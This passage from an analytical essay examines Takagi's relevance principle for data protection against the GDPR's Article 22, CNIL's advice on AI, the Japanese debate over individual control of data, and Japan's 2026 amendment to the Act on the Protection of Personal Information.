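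The member states have since dropped the new definition. The negotiating position they agreed in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026 would keep the GDPR's existing definition and add standards for replacing names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). If this survives the negotiations, it removes much of the danger in Takagi's example. The provisions on AI remain in dispute. The Council would open personal data to AI training, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and noyb called this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The package was still only a proposal in mid-November (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

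### Why Article 22 is too narrow

The relevance principle applies no matter how much of the decision a human makes. Article 22 of the GDPR, which many people look to for protection against unfair AI, is narrower. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and Takagi regards it as a special rule for a small group of cases. If the retail chain's recruiters give the score real consideration before they decide, Article 22 does not apply, even though the score may still depend on fishing.

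The projects in CNIL's 2025 advice included a tool that France Travail, the public employment agency, was building to suggest training courses for jobseekers using a language model. CNIL concluded that Article 22 did not appear to prohibit the tool, because advisers could depart from its suggestions and every jobseeker would be offered some training. CNIL and the agency still went through the jobseeker's file under Article 5(1)(c), the GDPR's relevance provision, to check where each item came from and whether the tool needed it. They found items that the tool had no use for and that might lead to bias or discrimination.

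This supports Takagi's view of Article 22, but it weakens his complaint that CNIL has overlooked relevance. CNIL did apply a looser standard than his, because it asked whether an item was useful. Musical taste can be useful for predicting repayment.

Takagi does not want to weaken Article 22. He argues that even a stronger version would leave most decisions to the relevance principle. The EU authorities want to keep the article as a prohibition with exceptions, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

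### Models that retain their training data

Takagi's division between training and use also faces some technical objections. The critics he quotes do not raise them, though CNIL supplies part of the evidence for them.

Takagi argues that a regression, a decision tree and a neural network all turn individual records into aggregate patterns and differ only in complexity. But some models don't aggregate records. A "nearest neighbour" model, for example, stores the training records and scores an applicant by finding the past employees most like her. Other models can memorise records by accident, and the regulator CNIL accepts in *AI and GDPR* that models may have memorised personal data.

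Suppose the applicant worked for the chain in 2023 and left after four months. Her old file is in the training data, and the model fits that file so closely that it reproduces her old result when given her details. The chain has then used her training record in a decision about her, even though no manager opened it. This violates Takagi's own condition. The Council of Europe set a similar limit, seeing no threat to privacy provided that "the results themselves are impersonal".

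Chatbots raise the same problem. Takagi says that models trained on web text do not, in normal operation, contain records of people's sensitive characteristics that can be looked up individually. But a recruiter can type in an applicant's name, and the chatbot may reproduce something from a page about her. So training should get the lighter rules for statistics only if the developer has tested the finished model and found that it does not reproduce individual records. This condition is compatible with Takagi's theory, but it would mean regulating some models as stores of personal data.

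### Proxies for irrelevant traits

An item can be relevant to a decision and still carry information about something irrelevant. Suppose managers at the retail chain used to drive out workers from an ethnic minority, many of whom lived far from the shops. These invented figures show how many workers stayed for a year:

| | 20-minute commute | 60-minute commute |
|---|---|---|
| Majority workers who stayed | 90% | 82% |
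| Minority workers who stayed | 70% | 62% |
| Minority share of workers | 10% | 60% |
| All workers who stayed | 88% | 70% |

The longer journey itself lowers the chance of staying by 8 percentage points. A model that uses only commuting time will lower its prediction by 18 points, because its estimate of the journey's effect includes part of the effect of the managers' prejudice. Commuting time passes the relevance test, yet everyone who lives far away gets a worse score than the journey justifies.

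The chain can correct this by including ethnicity in the training data. The algorithm can then separate the 8 points due to the journey from the 20 due to prejudice, and the chain can score all applicants as if they had the same ethnicity. This is a good argument for Takagi's permissive approach to training, since deleting ethnicity at the start would have made the decisions less fair. But the relevance principle doesn't require the correction, because the item is relevant and the fault is in the weight the model gives it. Weighting belongs to the logic of the decision, the part of the theory that Takagi has developed least.

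European law also makes the correction difficult. CNIL identified location data and gender inferred from surnames as possible sources of bias in the France Travail project. It noted that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data has no exception for auditing AI systems, although the EU's AI Act might allow this in defined cases.

### Judging free text

The relevance principle is easiest to apply to a table, where an inspector can check each column. Suppose the retail chain asks a language model to score cover letters, and one applicant mentions a church choir, a sick parent and ten years of working in shops. Only the shop work is clearly relevant, but the model receives all three details, and nobody can tell from the score which of them affected it.

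CNIL found a similar problem at France Travail, where advisers could type anything about a jobseeker into the tool, including details of health or family. It suggested fixed templates, lists of blocked words, on-screen warnings and staff training, but conceded that templates would make the tool less flexible and so reduce the benefit of using generative AI. A list of blocked words would also miss many indirect clues, such as an applicant's statement that she sings every Sunday morning, which hints at her religion without using a religious word.

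The chain could instead extract a fixed list of facts from each letter, such as qualifications and years of experience, and then score only those facts. The inspector could check the list, but the score would ignore whatever else the letter showed about the applicant. The inspector could also change one detail at a time, such as replacing the church choir with a chess club, and see whether the score changes. This catches only the details that someone thinks to test. Still, an inspector can't run this test on a human recruiter, who cannot reread a letter as if for the first time.

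The France Travail tool also shows that a system can be both treatment AI and generative AI. The agency built it on Mixtral, a general-purpose language model, and uses it to advise on individual jobseekers. Whether a model serves as treatment AI depends on how an organisation uses it, which fits Takagi's division between training and application better than his division between two kinds of AI.

His first condition for the law to apply in full, that there be a systematic series of operations, may then leave a gap. A retail chain that runs the same prompt over every applicant's letter meets this condition, but a shop manager who asks a chatbot about a single applicant may not, even though the answer could lead to that applicant's rejection.

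## Should people control their own data instead, and what did Japan enact in 2026?

Takagi's main opponents in Japan believe that people have a right to control their own information by deciding who may collect, use and share it. On this view, the lender in the music example wrongs its customer as soon as it looks through her playlists without asking.

### The case for control

The constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto thinks constant connection to the internet has changed what privacy requires. People could once watch a film in private by shutting the door. Now the streaming company knows what they watch, so Yamamoto wants them to be able to stop it from sharing that information with advertisers.

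His example of a care home is harder for Takagi. Monitoring the residents constantly would prevent injuries and save staff time, but one resident doesn't want to be watched and feels that the home is treating her as an object. The home's data may be accurate, the way she walks is relevant to whether she needs help, and the home may even make the right decision every time. Her entire complaint concerns what Takagi would class as the private sphere, a secondary interest in his theory.

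Yamamoto also argues that the constitutional right to privacy should influence how courts read the APPI. Article 3 of the APPI requires careful handling of personal information out of respect for the individual's personality. The cabinet's 2022 policy on data protection connects this article to Article 13 of the constitution, under which people must be respected as individuals. Takagi's evidence about the OECD's drafters can't refute this argument, because Japan could follow the OECD guidelines and still protect more than they require.

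The lawyer Ryoji Mori, quoted by Takagi, holds that people's involvement is an important element of proper data handling and "not merely a means". He thinks a system that gives people too little involvement cannot guarantee proper handling. MyDataJapan, which Takagi describes as a group of IT engineers, wants people to understand the risks in advance and control their data accordingly. It complains that companies disclose too little about the data they hold for anyone to do this.

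### The German census judgment

The Japanese theory of control resembles "informational self-determination", a right that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised in 1983 when citizens challenged a national census. The court said the right was not absolute. It let most of the census go ahead but struck down a provision allowing local authorities to use the answers to correct their population registers.

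Takagi focuses on a different passage, in which the court said that no item of data is insignificant once it is processed automatically. He cites this to support his view that the law must cover even trivial facts. He thinks the court was less concerned with self-determination than with its opposite, others using data to determine what happens to a person.

The ruling on population registers fits this reading well. People had to answer the census for statistical purposes, and the authorities could then have used their answers in dealing with them individually. But the court also worried that people who don't know what others have recorded about them may stop exercising their freedoms. Someone who stays away from a demonstration because she fears being recorded has lost some of her freedom before anyone makes a decision about her. Takagi could reply that she fears a later decision. But she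 may fear even an accurate decision, and then a guarantee of accuracy and relevance would not persuade her to attend.

### Is consent only a means?

Takagi accepts the rights to see, correct and stop the use of data, but not a right to prevent processing by refusing consent. Mori treats these two kinds of involvement together. According to Takagi, the Japanese government has declined to adopt the theory of control since the 1988 data protection law because it considers the right unclear. He also cites Frits Hondius, a Council of Europe official, who wrote that European rules had not adopted the similar theory of the American scholar Alan Westin.

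This history supports Takagi against the claim that the OECD guidelines established a right to control one's own data. It doesn't show that people have no such right, and Yamamoto bases the right on the constitution.

The dispute with Mori matters most for statistics. Suppose a pharmacy chain gives its customers' records to a research company, which produces a table of drug sales by age. Mori accepts that the chain can make the table itself without asking anyone, but he wants the customers involved if it gives the records to another company first. Takagi objects that Mori gives no reason, only the phrase "needless to say". He wants the law to forbid the research company from passing the records on or using them for anything else.

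Mori could argue that the customers chose to deal with the pharmacy, not with the research company. They now depend on the security and honesty of a company they have never heard of. Takagi's legal controls would reduce that risk, but the customers would still have no say in whether to take it.

### Can ordinary people judge the risks?

Takagi calls MyDataJapan's position "the logic of the strong". He says only experts can judge the risks, however much companies disclose. Asking everyone else for consent, he says, makes them worry that the request is a trap, or that pressing the button will make them responsible for what follows. When the PPC's secretariat asked one consumer group what harm it had in mind, the group answered that people who need a service have no real choice but to agree. Takagi thinks consumer groups should instead demand the right to refuse decisions based on irrelevant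 data.

Yamamoto answers this kind of criticism with a story about a swimming pool owner who doesn't want people to swim. The owner builds a pool in which nobody can swim, then tells people to give up because they lack the ability. Yamamoto thinks critics of consent make the same mistake. He wants the law to require screens that people can understand and systems that carry out their choices. He also points out that few voters read and understand party manifestos, and that this doesn't justify taking away their vote.

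The comparison with voting is a weaker argument than the pool example. Voters choose every few years, with parties and newspapers to help them. Someone who uses 60 online services and spends ten minutes on each privacy policy needs ten hours, and she must usually accept each policy whole or go without the service. Clearer screens would shorten the reading, but they wouldn't let her negotiate the terms.

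Takagi's own scheme has a similar problem, because it relies on people to notice bad decisions. A borrower can't know that her lender consults playlists unless it tells her, and even then she may not be able to judge how a score uses them. Takagi concedes that companies must disclose enough for people to find improper processing. He too therefore needs conditions that let people protect themselves, although he expects less of them than advocates of data control do.

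Because people can't catch everything, Takagi wants the PPC to check directly whether organisations use suitable data. His argument is most persuasive for schools, where a child's consent means little. But such checks also let officials decide what counts as a good reason for treating people differently. Yamamoto quotes another constitutional scholar, Yamada, who makes a similar objection to a theory based on a right to proper handling. Yamada fears that the theory assumes someone knows what will make everyone happy, and leaves that person in charge.

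Takagi could fairly answer that a regulator who forbids a lender to use playlists isn't choosing anyone's way of life. But in the care home, the monitoring serves a good purpose and uses relevant data, so a regulator who checked only purpose and relevance would approve it despite the resident's objection. The weakness of consent also doesn't show that a regulator's judgment should replace it, since the law could require both relevant data and consent.

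### The dispute in South Korea

South Korea's Constitutional Court recognised a right to self-determination over personal information in 2005. In 2020 the country amended its law to let organisations process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. The amendment also exempted them from answering requests to see, correct or delete such data. According to Takagi, civic groups complained to the court that pseudonymising the data already deprived people of their power to consent, and that the benefits would not necessarily reach everyone. The court rejected the complaint in 2023.

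The law professor Lee In-ho has since argued that the Korean right lets people take part in the processing of their data, but not control all of it. Takagi welcomes this as close to his own view. He thinks both countries became confused in the same way because their laws lack both the concept of a decision and a relevance requirement. The court's ruling supports Takagi less than Lee's argument does, because it shows that a country can recognise a right over one's own information and still allow personal data to be used for statistics without consent. Takagi may therefore not need to reject the right to get the exception he wants.

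### The PPC's four risks

Takagi, Yamamoto, Mori and MyDataJapan all took part in the PPC's 2024 consultation on four risks to individuals. Most respondents wanted the PPC to consider all four, including the loss of control, which Takagi says is outside the law's purpose.

They agreed more on what to do. The PPC's secretariat reported that most of them saw no need to involve people when a developer trains generative AI on their data, because training was not expected to affect any of them directly. Some disagreed, including those who regard personal data as the person's property. Yamamoto, however, writes that using data to develop AI does not, in principle, conflict with the interests of the people whose data it is. He and Takagi can therefore support much the same exception for different reasons.

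The reasons still matter for the details. The PPC's *「「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討」の今後の検討の進め方」に対して寄せられた意見の概要* (2025), a digest of later comments, includes a demand that any exception to consent start from the right to informational self-determination, which would put the burden on whoever wants the exception. Another comment proposed that the rules for statistics should forbid decisions about individuals instead of re-identification. The digest names neither commenter, though the second comment is very close to Takagi's theory.

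### What Takagi proposed and what parliament enacted

Takagi wants parliament to add the relevance requirement that it left out of the laws of 1988 and 2003. He would also give people the right to stop an organisation from using irrelevant data to evaluate or make decisions about them. A borrower who found her favourite genre of music in her credit file could demand that the lender stop using that information, and the PPC could intervene whether or not she complained.

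The amendment to the APPI does not include these measures. The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026, which some accounts mistake for the date of enactment. Parliament passed it on 10 July and the government promulgated it on 17 July, as PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) confirms. It became Act No. 56 of 2026, and most of it will take effect by July 2028. The table compares the Act with what Takagi wanted. It draws on the PPC's *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), which set out the plans for the bill, and lawyer Masayuki Watanabe's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026), which describes the final text in detail.

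| What Takagi wanted | What the 2026 Act does |
|---|---|
| Data must be relevant to the purpose | Adds no such rule |
| People can stop the use of irrelevant data | Makes it easier to stop the use of facial data and of data about under-16s |
| The PPC intervenes over irrelevant data | Gives the PPC wider powers and new financial penalties, but no relevance rule to enforce |
| Statistics need no consent | Removes the need for consent to share data for statistics, on conditions |
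| Sharing needs no general consent rule | Keeps the rule but adds exceptions, as when a booking site passes a guest's details to a hotel |

The exception for statistics comes closest to Takagi's proposals. For example, a hospital no longer needs patients' consent to give their records to a company that is training a model to recognise general patterns of disease, if the company will use the records only for statistics. Both must publish their names and a description of the work, and make a written agreement. The company may use the records only for the work described and may not normally pass them on. This follows Takagi's preference for controlling what the recipient does with the data over asking each person for consent. The PPC doesn't credit him with the idea in its plans, though he told the January 2025 meeting that he believed the commission had taken up questions he had raised.

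The hospital may even supply records with names in them. The government told parliament that it would not require every supplier to remove names first, but that leaving them in would be illegal if the work plainly didn't need them and the supplier could easily remove them. Opposition parties in the upper house tried to exclude sensitive data, such as medical histories, from the exception, but lost the vote. In June the office of the politician Ryo Koriyama (郡山りょう事務所, 2026) had warned in a briefing that the bill could shift the law towards letting data flow without people's involvement.

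The Act is less clear about treatment AI. Suppose three retail chains want to give their employees' records to a developer to train a model that predicts which job applicants will stay. Takagi would count the training as statistics and apply the relevance principle when the chains score an applicant. But the Act's exception covers only work whose results are not information about an individual, and the government told parliament that scoring individuals does not qualify. Watanabe concludes that AI for scoring job applicants generally falls outside the exception.

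If that rules out training as well as scoring, Japan has come closer to the French regulator's position than to Takagi's, and the chains will generally need their employees' consent to share the records. If it rules out only the scoring, they can train the model without consent, and no relevance rule will apply when they use it. Takagi would probably find the second outcome worse, because his case for freer training assumes that the law will regulate the decisions. The PPC may settle the question in its detailed rules. *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026), which it issued in August, was still a draft list of what those rules and the cabinet's orders must cover.

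One of the new penalties sounds like an application of Takagi's theory. The PPC can confiscate a company's gains from supplying personal information to someone who is likely to use it for unjust discrimination. The case must involve more than 1,000 people and serious harm, and the company must have failed to take proper care. Suppose a music app sells its customers' favourite genres to a lender with their consent. Takagi would call the lender's use of this data discrimination, but the Act doesn't define discrimination as the use of irrelevant data. Even if the PPC accepted his definition, this penalty would fall on the app company, not the lender.

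The customer would have trouble stopping the lender herself. The new rights to stop the use of data don't help an adult whose playlist is being used. An earlier reform lets her object when the handling of her data is likely to harm her rights or legitimate interests, and she could argue that using irrelevant data does so. But she would have to persuade the lender, the PPC or a court that this wording includes the relevance principle.

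The Act also protects an interest that Takagi considers secondary. It creates a category for information that someone could use to contact a person, such as a phone number, an email address or an online identifier, even where that information does not count as personal information. Companies may not obtain it by deception or use it in ways that encourage wrongdoing. Watanabe explains that the harm often comes from fraud, stalking or illegal sales calls rather than from identification itself. These rules address one of the risks on the PPC's list, the risk of direct approaches.

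Relevance has a small place in Japanese policy. According to the minutes of the January 2025 meeting, the PPC lists it among the principles that ministries should consider when designing policies that use personal data. But those principles are guidance for government and would not bind a private lender.

Parliament also did not ask for a relevance rule in the future. A committee in each house attached a 14-point resolution to the bill, and Watanabe's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (2026) reprints both. Neither resolution mentions relevance to a decision. In the fifth point of each, the committee asks the government to keep studying how to regulate profiling, because companies can infer people's beliefs and other sensitive facts from the advertisements they view and the things they buy. Takagi thinks the harm comes from decisions, not inferences. A rule against sensitive inferences could stop a lender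 from inferring a customer's religion but still let it base her credit limit on her taste in music.
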